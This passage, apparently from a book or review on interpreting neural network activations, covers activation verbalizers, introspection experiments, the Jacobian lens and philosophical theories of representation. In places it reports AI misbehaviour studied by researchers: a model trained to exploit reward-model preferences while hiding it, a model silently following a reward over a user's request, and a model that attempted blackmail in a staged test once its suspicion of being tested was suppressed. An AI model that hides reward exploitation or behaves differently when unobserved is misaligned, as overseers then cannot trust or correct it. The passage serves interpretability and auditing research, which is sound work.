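Most of the false claims were close to the truth. For a passage about Korean history, the verbalizer named a well-known royal chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur when the researchers applied the verbalizer to neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore advise users to look for recurring themes in the descriptions and not to rely on single statements.

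An invented example suggests why training allows such mistakes. Suppose a vector has two numbers, one for "Korea" and one for "history", and the target's state is (0.8, 0.6). The reconstructor turns "a text about history" into (0, 1), which has a squared error of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. If the verbalizer adds "it mentions King Jungjong", the reconstructor produces (0.7, 0.7) and the error falls to 0.02. The king's name lowers the error because it is Korean, whether or not he appears in the text.

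Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested something similar by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim harmed it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both effects were noisy. The researchers note that false claims did not become rarer over time, though one might expect such a difference to have that effect.

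### Descriptions that come from the describer

Any claim about the input text can be checked against the text, but someone who has the text hardly needs a verbalizer to summarise it. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether verbalizers supply anything more. They call information privileged if it can be obtained by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

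Li and colleagues examined two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts a vector into a copy of the model with no further training, while LIT trains the copy to answer questions, much as activation oracles do. In a common test, the target model receives a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the verbalizer is asked for the country's currency. Li and colleagues repeated this test with a baseline that received the text and the question but no vectors. The table shows the share of correct answers across six kinds of question.

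| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only, no vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The test can't show that a verbalizer has read information from the target, because the verbalizer can name the currency of the United States on its own. Thornton criticized cluster analysis on similar grounds, because the data alone gave the same result.

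The verbalizer does not receive the text, so Li and colleagues checked whether it could recover the text from the vectors. They trained another model to turn Llama's activation vectors back into the original words, then had Llama answer the questions from the reconstructed texts. This method matched LIT on most kinds of question when it was given the vectors for a whole text.

The harder test uses facts that only the target was trained on. Li and colleagues invented people with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes fit the stereotypes associated with each person's name. In the second, they are shuffled among the people. In the third, the people and their attributes are pure fantasy, so general knowledge can't help. When asked for a person's country, LIT was right 72 per cent of the time in the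 first version, 3 per cent in the second and never in the third. With shuffled attributes, its answers matched the stereotypes better than what the target had learned.

Li and colleagues then reversed the setup, training the verbalizer on the fantasy people and giving it vectors from a target that had not been trained on them. A faithful verbalizer should have found nothing about these people in the vectors. LIT instead gave the favourite food from its own training data 45 per cent of the time and the country 12 per cent of the time. The country figure may be little better than guessing, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. The food figure clearly shows the verbalizer reporting what it had learned in training as if it came from the target.

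Karvonen and colleagues reply to this objection with their own version of the shuffled test. Their oracles, trained on more varied tasks, named the right attribute about 14 per cent of the time for three open models, compared with 5 per cent for untrained copies. For Claude Haiku 3.5 the figure was 35 per cent, but the more varied training made no clear difference there. The oracles had never learned about these people, so some of the information probably came from the vectors. But part of the improvement could come from learning to give short answers of the right type, since a guess such as "pizza" will sometimes be correct. Giving the same oracles vectors from a target model that had not learned the biographies would show how often such guesses are correct.

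The secret words are better evidence because the oracle could not have read the word in the prompt or remembered it from its own training. Together, the two studies suggest that verbalizers can read privileged information, but do so unreliably and fill the gaps with what they already know.

An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raises a similar problem. They examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on invented documents about an Oxford study. The study had supposedly found that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, have 52 unusual preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes. The model had learned to exploit these preferences and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent using a natural language autoencoder could discover this without access to the training documents, which agents with earlier tools could not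 do reliably. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the Oxford study.

None of those documents were among the texts used to train the autoencoder. But its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned about the study in the same way as its target and could have mentioned the study from memory. The results from a second autoencoder, trained on vectors from a later layer, count against this. It mentioned some of the specific preferences but not reward models. If the descriptions had come only from the verbalizer's memory, the choice of layer should have made little difference.

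### Picking out a vector and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld make a more basic objection, which would apply even to a verbalizer that added nothing of its own. A text can contain enough information to identify a vector without correctly explaining what the vector does. In their example, a description first gives the kind of apologetic word that activates the state, such as "sorry", and then interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part. Someone could then delete the second part without changing the score, or replace it with a false account of the state's purpose, as long as the new wording didn't affect the reconstruction.

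The deletion experiment fits this argument. If the score measured truth, all false claims would affect it equally, but a false claim near the subject helped the reconstruction more than one far from it. The deleted claims were all about the input text, so the experiment did not test any claim about what the model was doing.

Besides reporting the reconstruction score, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions and measured the effect on the target model. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", which it normally rhymed with "rabbit". The description of its state at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrot" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" throughout the description, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the two vectors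 to the target's state at that point. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the whole state with the vector for the edited text did not have this effect in Opus 4.6, but it did work in Claude Haiku 3.5, in the layer where the planning takes place.

The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the added vector might just have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random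 change. The researchers warn that the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and that they could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal connection, but they say the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. The edits also do not show what the state is. It might be a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain numbers, and all three would respond to the edit in the same way. This objection is right, but it applies to most interventions. For example, replacing Anna's identity cue in the toy network could not show whether the cue stood for Anna or for her scarf.

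Where such checks are possible, a description can be useful even if parts of it are wrong. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

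Šekrst and Geld point out that the advice is hardest to follow where people most want to use the tool, such as in finding out whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each of a model's responses and checked whether any of their descriptions mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses had such a description, and on seven of those ten the model never expressed the suspicion in writing. Such descriptions also appeared in two of 50 real coding conversations, both times in discussions about designing tests. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and adding a vector associated with being tested raised it. The measure clearly responds to some difference between tests and ordinary use, but a state that registered only artificial wording or the format of an exam question would produce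 the same pattern. There is no independent record of what the model believed.

### Asking a model about its own activations

Instead of training a second model, researchers can ask the target model about its own internal states. But language models have learned from many human descriptions of inner life, and they can write one whether or not it is related to their activations. Lindsey (2026) addresses this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first released in 2025, by inserting a state whose content the experimenter knows.

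The experimenter plants the concept "bread" by recording the model's activation vector for a prompt about bread, subtracting the average vector for other concepts, and adding the difference to the model's activations during a new conversation. The experimenter tells the model that someone may have injected a thought and asks whether it notices one. In control trials, nothing is injected. A planted concept can also make the model more likely to write the word "bread", and the model could then infer the answer from its own text. The important trials are therefore those in which the model reports an injected thought before writing anything that reveals the concept.

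Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time, most often when the researchers injected it about two thirds of the way through the network. The rate is low, but a model that was guessing would seldom name the right concept out of so many, and it would also report thoughts in the control trials. In a later study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, models made no false reports across a variety of prompts.

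*Latent Introspection* (2026) repeated the experiment with an open model, Qwen-32B. The researchers changed the model's activations while it processed the first part of the conversation and stopped before asking the question, so the model could detect the change only through its stored earlier states. In its written answers, the model denied that anything had been injected. But when the researchers translated its intermediate activations into probabilities for the next word, they found clear signs of detection that faded in the last few layers.

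The prompt also made a large difference. When it included accurate information about how introspection might work in a language model, sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model was less good at identifying the injected concept. Perfect identification among nine concepts would provide log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information, but *Latent Introspection* reports 1.05 bits with the more informative prompt and 0.62 without it.

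A model's denial is weak evidence that it has no access to a state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that the ability to detect injections comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But removing the directions associated with refusing requests improved detection by about 50 per cent, so post-training also seems to suppress some of these reports. Adding a single trained vector improved detection by about 75 per cent.

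Researchers can also train the ability directly. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights learned to report injected concepts. It correctly named some that had not occurred in its training, such as "volcano", so the skill can extend to new concepts. But the researchers taught the model which sentence to produce when its activations had been altered, so it became something like a probe that gives its output in words.

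These experiments answer unusually well whether a model's report is correct and whether the model uses the state it reports. The experimenter injected the concept, so the correct answer is known, and the report changes with the state, so the model must use that state at least for reporting. The experiments do not show that models monitor their activations in ordinary use. An injected vector is abnormal, and a model might detect the disturbance without being able to report the states it produces by itself.

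### Words that a state could lead to

The injected vectors in Lindsey's experiment came from outside. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that arise on their own and that the model could put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, needs neither a second model nor labelled examples. It asks how a small change in an activation vector would affect the words the model produces, now or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers calculate

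J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation vector in that layer and h_final is the vector in the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 ordinary texts. Multiplying J by the weights that turn the last layer into words gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. A state far along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at that position or a later one.

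At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are active beyond what chance would produce. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the states that a few of these directions can express. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. They compare it to the global workspace, a proposal from neuroscience that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, including speech. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists known for work on that theory, found several close similarities between the two in an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

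This method takes its names from the target model's own vocabulary and weights, so the interpreter supplies much less of the meaning than with a verbalizer. But the researchers still chose to look for words the model might write. The basic version has no separate direction for a concept that takes several tokens to express, and the results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network.

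Gurnee and colleagues test whether the model uses the concepts they read from its internal state by swapping two of them. They measure how much of each concept's direction the state contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged. If the directions for "soccer" and "rugby" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the state (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) becomes (0.1, 0.9, 0.4). When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had selected soccer from a list of sports but not yet named it, this swap made it name rugby. This result is not very surprising, because the method selects directions for their effect on the words a model writes.

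A more demanding test uses words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers had the model complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" was active in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the answers themselves worked only in later layers, which suggests that the earlier swap did not work merely because the direction for "ant" contained a little of the direction for "6". The model seems to work out the animal first and use it to find the number.

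The same swap should also work for different questions about one thing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports in a summary for general readers that replacing France with China correctly changed the answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the full set of 192 trials, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words.

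These results are less open to Sutter and colleagues' objection that training can adjust a linear map until every swap gives the desired answer. Gurnee and colleagues calculated their directions from general text before choosing any swap, so the predictions could fail, and quite often did.

They also compared the J-space with the rest of the activation vector. They built a vector for each concept by another method, split it into parts inside and outside the J-space, and swapped each part separately. The table shows how often each swap had the predicted effect.

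| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 6 to 15 per cent of the variation in a concept's vector, yet it produced most of the effect. The last row shows that the other part worked mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. A probe that finds the direction with the clearest signal could easily pick up the larger part, which these tasks hardly use.

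The lens also revealed a suspicion of being tested. While Sonnet 4.5 read a staged scenario that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive, words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active, and it never attempted blackmail. Anthropic reports that it sometimes did when researchers suppressed the directions for these words. Unlike the descriptions of Opus 4.6, this shows that the state affects behaviour. It is also unclear here whether the state is a belief about being tested or a more general sense that the story is invented.

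Even in the J-space, a readable state may have no effect on the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal state for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, although "Spanish" had been just as readable during that task.

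The lens can also fail to show information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of equal width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet the lens showed no numbers, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked how long a line was, and the same swap then changed the answer from 46 to 65.

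## Whether a state can have meaning without an outside interpreter

Replacing a human interpreter with an activation verbalizer doesn't solve the old problem of where meaning comes from, because the verbalizer has unlabelled internal states too. If a state has meaning only when something else interprets it, then an interpreter inside the same brain or network would need an interpreter as well, because it would interpret by entering a state of its own. Lőrincz (2004), in *Intelligent Encoding and Economical Communication in the Visual Stream*, calls this endless regress the homunculus fallacy, after the imaginary little man in the head who looks at what the senses deliver. Unless something stops the regress, meaning must always come from outside.

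### A loop instead of a chain of interpreters

Lőrincz stops it by reversing the roles. The internal state doesn't need an interpretation, because it interprets the input, and it does so by reconstructing it. In the simplest version, the hidden layer h produces a reconstruction y of the input x, and the remaining error e corrects h:

y = Qh,  e = x − y,  h ← h + We

Q and W are tables of weights, and the corrections stop when We, the weighted errors, is zero. Suppose the input is two dots that are normally equally bright, and there is one hidden unit with value h. Q copies h to both dots, and W adds up a quarter of each error. If both dots have brightness 4 and h starts at 0, the first correction is 2 and the next is 1, so h moves through 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 towards 4. If W used half of each error, h would reach 4 in one step. Every round of interpretation uses the same two layers rather than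 a further interpreter, and the rounds converge.

The loop can also fill in missing input. With the better weights and an input of 4 and 0, h settles at 2 and the network reconstructs two dots of equal brightness. Lőrincz illustrates this with pictures of horizontal and vertical bars with some pixels missing. Nine small networks each reconstructed a patch of 6 × 6 pixels. A higher network collected their hidden states and overwrote them, which improved the completion of the bars.

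EMPATH's compression network also reproduced its input from hidden values, though without a correcting loop. Nobody has to read those values for the reconstruction to work, so Lőrincz's answer removes the need for a chain of interpreters. But it doesn't determine what the values stand for. In a linear version of EMPATH, a rotation could change every hidden unit without changing the reproduced faces. Lőrincz's loop also compares only numbers with numbers, so it would settle into the same state if a microphone delivered the same numbers as a camera.

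### Meaning assigned by an observer

The philosopher John Searle, whose 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* Lőrincz cites for the fallacy, takes the other option. For Searle, a computer's states mean something only because people use them to mean something. The regress ends with those people, whose thoughts have meaning in their own right because of how brains work.

Othello-GPT supports part of this view. An Othello board, including the four starting discs, looks the same when rotated 180 degrees. If someone swapped the names of opposite squares, so that A1 became H8, every training game would still be legal. The researchers' list matching words to squares, rather than anything inside the model, therefore determines whether one of the model's 60 words stands for the corner A1 or the corner H8.

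The observer supplies the names, but the network's behaviour rules out most ways of assigning them. When Li and colleagues changed a disc in the model's internal state, the model's predicted moves changed as the rules of Othello require. Someone who had assigned the names of the squares at random would have predicted the wrong changes.

### Meaning as information

Fred Dretske and other philosophers start from the information a state carries, in the way that a tree's rings carry information about its age. This information doesn't require an observer, because the rings would depend on the tree's age even if nobody counted them. But a theory of this kind has trouble accounting for mistakes, as does the first of Baker and colleagues' three levels.

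Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, get round this by separating what a state represents from what caused it. In their definition, a state h represents a signal s if

s = π(h)

where π is a chosen readout procedure. The state misrepresents if the readout differs from the true signal. Suppose someone sees a rope and reports a snake. If π is the person's report, the state in their visual cortex represents a snake, although a rope caused it. The definition also covers dreams. If a decoder trained on a waking person's brain activity gives "dog" while the person sleeps, the sleeping brain's state represents a dog.

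Many different states can represent the same thing by this definition, and Onoo and colleagues measured how different they can be. They added noise to the activation vectors of image and language models, then searched for an input that would produce the noisy vector. In the lower layers of the image network VGG19, this recovered the original picture almost perfectly even when the noisy vector's correlation with the original was only 0.3. Results were similar for some language models but worse for GPT-2. A hand-built system of 100 units, each responding most strongly to one region of a one-dimensional input, was also robust to noise. So the effect requires many more units than are needed to represent the input, but it doesn't require learning.

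The problem with the definition is that someone has to choose π. Hewitt and Liang's largest probe recovered most of their random tags from ELMo's hidden states. By this definition, the state for "dog" would represent an adverb if "dog" had been randomly assigned that tag. Onoo and colleagues do exclude readouts that can't tell any two signals apart, but this probe passes that test. The definition therefore makes the interpreter part of what representation means, as Allen's does with observer models. It also treats a person's own report and a laboratory's decoder alike, although only the report comes from the person's brain.

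### What a state is for

In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a book by Andy Clark, Stich (1994) complains that connectionists constantly write about representation without saying what they mean by it. If a network learns a pattern gradually, when does it begin to represent the pattern, and can it represent it a little? When does it misrepresent something? Stich also cites William Ramsey's suspicion that the notion contributes nothing to connectionist theories.

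Ruth Millikan's theory explains how a state can be wrong. In her theory, one part of a system uses the state to do a job, and the state's meaning depends on what it must indicate for that part to succeed. Evolution can supply the job, so no observer is necessary. For example, a frog has a state that makes it snap at small moving things. This helped its ancestors survive because those things were often flies, so the state stands for food and is wrong when a pellet triggers it.

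Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, develops a theory for networks whose purpose comes from training. The smallest meaningful items are clusters of activation vectors, rather than single units. To find out what a cluster represents, Shea collects the inputs that fall in it and that the trained network handles correctly. The cluster represents the property that these inputs share, that distinguishes them from the inputs in other clusters, and that is relevant to what the outputs represent. In NETtalk, one cluster would represent that the middle letter is a vowel. If a consonant in a new word fell in that cluster, the network would misrepresent the letter as a vowel and usually mispronounce it.

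On this account, a network handles new inputs correctly because they share a relevant property with earlier inputs and therefore fall in the same clusters. Representation thus helps explain the network's success, which the training examples alone don't explain. Shea contrasts this with an often retold but unpublished case of a network that learned to find tanks in photographs but failed on new photographs. The original photographs with tanks were taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned the difference in light.

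Shea's rule also handles Kolen's untrained networks sensibly. They had clusters but performed no task correctly, so under the rule the clusters have no content. Bullinaria's network, which pronounced "give" correctly although its "i" lay among the long vowels, is a harder test. Shea's rule would exclude the label "long vowel" for this cluster, because not all of its correctly pronounced members have one. "Vowel before a consonant and a final e" would fit better and is relevant to pronunciation. But the network must then use differences within the cluster to pronounce "give" and "gibe" differently. Shea accepts that such cases need a finer level of description, which makes it less clear why the clusters should count as the basic items.

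The theory doesn't remove the need for an outside interpreter either. Shea writes that it "does not endow networks with original intentionality"; in other words, their states get their meaning from elsewhere. The experimenter decides what the outputs stand for, and the hidden clusters get their meaning from the outputs. In an animal, evolution or learning from rewards might determine what the outputs stand for instead.

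Accounts that rely on history also imply that two identical systems can differ in what their states represent. Philosophers discuss this using Donald Davidson's swampman, a being that by pure chance exactly matches a living person but has no past. If a random number generator happened to produce Othello-GPT's weights, the resulting model would, on these accounts, have no purpose because it was never trained. Its states would therefore not represent a board, even though every intervention on them would have the same effect as in the original. Shea accepts a role for history, but someone who wants to predict what the model will do next has little reason to care about its history.

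### A structure shared with the world

Paul Churchland proposed that meaning lies partly in how a network's states relate to one another. A map represents a coast because the distances on the map match those on the ground, and the arrangement of activation vectors might match the world in the same way. Networks with different weights could then share meanings. As evidence, Churchland cited Laakso and Cottrell's comparisons of the arrangements of states in different networks. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that such similarities don't show that two networks' states mean similar things.

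The network that learned an English and an Italian family tree of identical shape shows that structure alone cannot determine which family its internal states represent. Swapping each English person with the Italian in the same position leaves the full set of facts unchanged, so an arrangement of internal states that matches one family matches the other equally well. Only the list that assigns a name to each input unit can determine which family is represented.

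Most of the world is less symmetrical than these trees, and a richer structure fits fewer things. But two things can share even a rich structure. Barenholtz found that much of the geographic information in Llama-2 was also present in word associations, so a match between the model's states and a map of the world may partly be a match with text about the world. Structure seems to limit what a state can mean without always determining it. Where it doesn't, a causal connection to one family or one coast would have to determine the meaning.

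### Knowledge in the system and knowledge to the system

Even if a state has a meaning, the network may be unable to do much with it. NETtalk separates vowels from consonants, but it can't count the vowels in a word unless someone attaches new outputs and trains them. In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith call this "knowledge in the system" as opposed to "knowledge to the system". They argue that a human mind goes further by re-describing what it knows in a form it can use for other purposes.

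The idea came from Karmiloff-Smith's studies of children, and *Representational Redescription* (McClelland, 2021) gives one example. In French, "un mouchoir" can mean both "a handkerchief" and "one handkerchief". Children first learn to use the phrase correctly. Later, some say "un de mouchoir" when they mean the number, an error that shows they now distinguish the two meanings. Later still, they return to the correct phrase. In Karmiloff-Smith's account, success rather than failure starts this process, so it begins where the training of a network normally ends.

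Clark and Karmiloff-Smith considered several ways to build such a system. One was to copy the trained network and remove the copy's least important units, a technique that Mozer and Smolensky had called skeletonization. The original would keep its skill, and the leaner copy might be easier to manipulate.

Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, accepts the distinction and illustrates it with the newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The behaviour has an obvious evolutionary rationale, but the chick has no idea of it. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that people can use language because they can re-describe their knowledge, and that theories like Dennett's "get the cart before the horse", but Dennett suggests that re-description depends on learning a language.

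In Dennett's account, a child who often hears "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" begins to repeat the words near the stove with little idea of what they mean. The words are still useful because the child can recognise them independently of the situation. Similarly, someone searching thousands of shoeboxes for a key can mark each finished box with a tick, but not with a faint smudge, which might have been there already. Once a child has such labels, the labels can themselves become objects of thought, whereas a polar bear deals expertly with snow but can't consider snow in general.

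This suggests another way to stop the regress, although Dennett presents it as speculation about development. The first labels need no inner interpreter, because they start as familiar sounds and acquire meaning through use. But a child learns these sounds from people who already understand them, so the account explains how meaning gets into a new mind rather than where it first came from.

Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, doubts that re-description has to produce new representations. Karmiloff-Smith had asked children to draw a man that does not exist. A child who leaves out a leg may just have learned to apply an old concept, "leg", to an old drawing routine. New processes that use existing knowledge flexibly would then be enough. Carassa and Tirassa (1994), in *Representational redescription and cognitive architectures*, similarly argue that the redescription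 model is about how a system uses knowledge rather than how it represents it. Browne (1997), in *Putting knowledge to work*, agrees that explicit knowledge helps to explain flexible behaviour but finds no clear role for the idea that such knowledge is available to consciousness.

Abrahamsen also sees practical problems with the copied network. Suppose a network has learned that a lump of clay keeps the same amount of substance when its shape changes, and a copy of it should now learn that the weight stays the same too. The new inputs have to enter through units that play matching roles, but the units don't carry the labels people write on diagrams, so it is unclear how the system itself could match them. Cluster analysis might supply explicit categories, as Finch and Chater had suggested, but different clustering methods give different results, and someone would have to choose one.

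Later researchers built parts of such a system. *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (2007) describes a second network that takes the first network's internal states as input and learns to reproduce them or use them in another task. The second network resembles a probe, but it is part of the system. McClelland describes work by Andrew Lampinen in which an activation pattern specifies the weights of a network that plays a game. Another network learned to convert the pattern for winning into one for losing, and could then do this for games whose patterns it had not been trained to convert. But McClelland points out that Lampinen carried out the active part of the re-description, whereas Karmiloff-Smith thought learners do this themselves. Language models that report an injected concept also make a state available for a new purpose, but only after an experimenter asks.

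### Aleksander's internal pictures

Igor Aleksander tried to give a network internal states that need no list of labels. In an article for Times Higher Education, he recalls building the pattern recogniser WISARD in 1984 and noticing how little it recognised things the way a person does. WISARD stored combinations of dots from the training pictures of each class, and assigned a new picture to the class with the most matching combinations. It output a label, which meant something only to someone who knew the classes. In the early 1990s Aleksander therefore developed Magnus, which was meant to reconstruct what it perceived in an "awareness area".

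Magnus used what Aleksander calls iconic training. Unlike an ordinary hidden unit, each internal unit has a training target, which is one dot of the picture the network is perceiving. The units are "weightless neurons", which use look-up tables instead of weights. During training, the experimenter sets the whole layer to the picture, and each neuron stores the output, black or white, that goes with the current values of the neurons it takes input from. Afterwards the picture persists, because each neuron receives those same values and gives the stored output.

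Aleksander and Gamez (2009), in *Iconic Training and Effective Information*, trained a layer of 98 × 98 neurons on pictures of Einstein, Mandela, Obama and Sarkozy. With 32 random connections per neuron, the layer consistently settled from random dots into one of the four faces. With six connections per neuron, it could still settle into Obama's or Sarkozy's face, but Einstein's and Mandela's merged into one blurred face.

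The merging happens because a neuron can receive the same values for two faces that require opposite outputs. The neuron then deletes the stored entry and answers at random. If two pictures agree in 70 per cent of their dots, a neuron with six random connections has a probability of 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12 of receiving identical values from both. With 32 connections, the probability is only about 0.00001. The pictures of Einstein and Mandela agree in more dots than the others do because both have large white areas.

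In another version, each neuron took input from a 5 × 5 patch around it. This layer could still restore a face after the researchers replaced 70 per cent of it with noise. But when the layer started from completely random dots, it settled into a patchwork of several faces, and 30 such trials produced 30 different patchworks.

The researchers also calculated how much information a final state provides about the state in which the layer started. The layer has 2⁹⁶⁰⁴ possible states. If a quarter of them lead to each face, reaching a particular face provides

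log₂ 2⁹⁶⁰⁴ − log₂ 2⁹⁶⁰² = 9,604 − 9,602 = 2 bits

The patchworks provide more information, since fewer starting states lead to each one, but they don't depict anyone. Aleksander and Gamez conclude that more information of this kind doesn't mean more knowledge about the world, which also counts against defining meaning by the amount of information alone.

Finally, they added a second layer to act as a simple retina. When the inner layer was in the Einstein state and a picture of Obama appeared on the retina, the inner layer changed to Obama within six steps. When only part of Sarkozy's face appeared, the inner layer completed it. The researchers had to try several settings to get this balance, because states that are too stable don't change in response to new input.

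The experiments show that a network can hold and complete a picture without a label for it. But the state visibly resembles the face only because the researchers display the neurons in the same order as the dots. If they shuffled the display and left the connections alone, the network would behave identically, but nobody would recognise Einstein. The researchers also chose the faces, matched each neuron to a dot and decided when the network should learn. In *Phenomenal Weightless Machines*, Aleksander and Morton (2009) train a similar network on a sequence of pictures of a crow making a tool, and concede that such a state is still a "third person" view. They propose linking the internal picture to eye and head movements, so that it represents a world that stays put while the system moves.

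### Choe's agent

In *Learning What the Internal State Means, Through Action*, Choe makes movement the basis of meaning. A neuroscientist who shows lines to an animal can compare each line with the response in the animal's brain, but the brain itself has only the response. Choe compares this to sitting in a closed room and watching lights blink without knowing whether a camera or a microphone controls them. Yet after surgeons redirected ferrets' visual nerves to the hearing area of the brain, the ferrets behaved as if they could see with it.

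Choe's answer is an agent that moves a small window over a picture. Filters respond to lines at different angles, and the number of the strongest filter is the agent's internal state s. The agent isn't told which angle belongs to which number. It learns a table R(s, a), the probability of making movement a in state s, and its reward is

ρ = r_t · r_(t+1)

where r_t and r_(t+1) are the lists of all the filters' responses before and after the movement. The reward is high if strong responses stay the same. The agent then adds 0.002ρ to the table entry for that movement and rescales the row so that its probabilities add up to 1.

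Suppose there are four filters and eight directions of movement, each with an initial probability of 0.125. The window lies on a long diagonal line, and the responses are (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0), so the state is 2. If the agent moves along the line, the responses stay the same:

ρ = 0.1² + 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.83

The probability of this movement rises to about 0.1265. If the agent moves across the line instead, the responses might become (0.2, −0.3, 0.1, 0.4). The reward is 0.02 − 0.27 + 0.01 = −0.24, and the probability of moving that way falls to about 0.1246. After many steps, most of the probability in state 2 should lie on the two opposite directions along the line, ideally 0.5 on each. State 2 now makes the agent move diagonally, so its window travels at the same angle as the line.

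The learned tables came close to the ideal with artificial pictures and photographs of flowers, ducks and plants. The agent therefore found the right movement for each state without a label or comparing its states with the picture. Its states also pass the test of use by design, since changing state 2 to another state would change where the agent moves.

But the experimenter still supplied the goal of keeping the internal state constant, a role that evolution plays in Millikan's theory. The agent also had to move, since standing still would have kept the state constant but taught it nothing. Choe assumes that an agent knows its own actions more directly than what it perceives, and notes that it could learn nothing in a world without structure. The only meaning the agent learns is the angle of a line. Choe also found that a network learned to classify triangles, circles and squares faster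 and more accurately from records of movements than from records of visual input, but people again supplied the names of the shapes.

The first version of the agent had ready-made filters. In a later version, the filters developed together with the table of movements, and the learned table looked disordered. When the researchers sorted the filters by angle and rearranged the rows to match, most of the expected diagonal pattern appeared. The sorting did not affect the agent, because each filter kept its own row, but the researchers needed it to see what the agent had learned.
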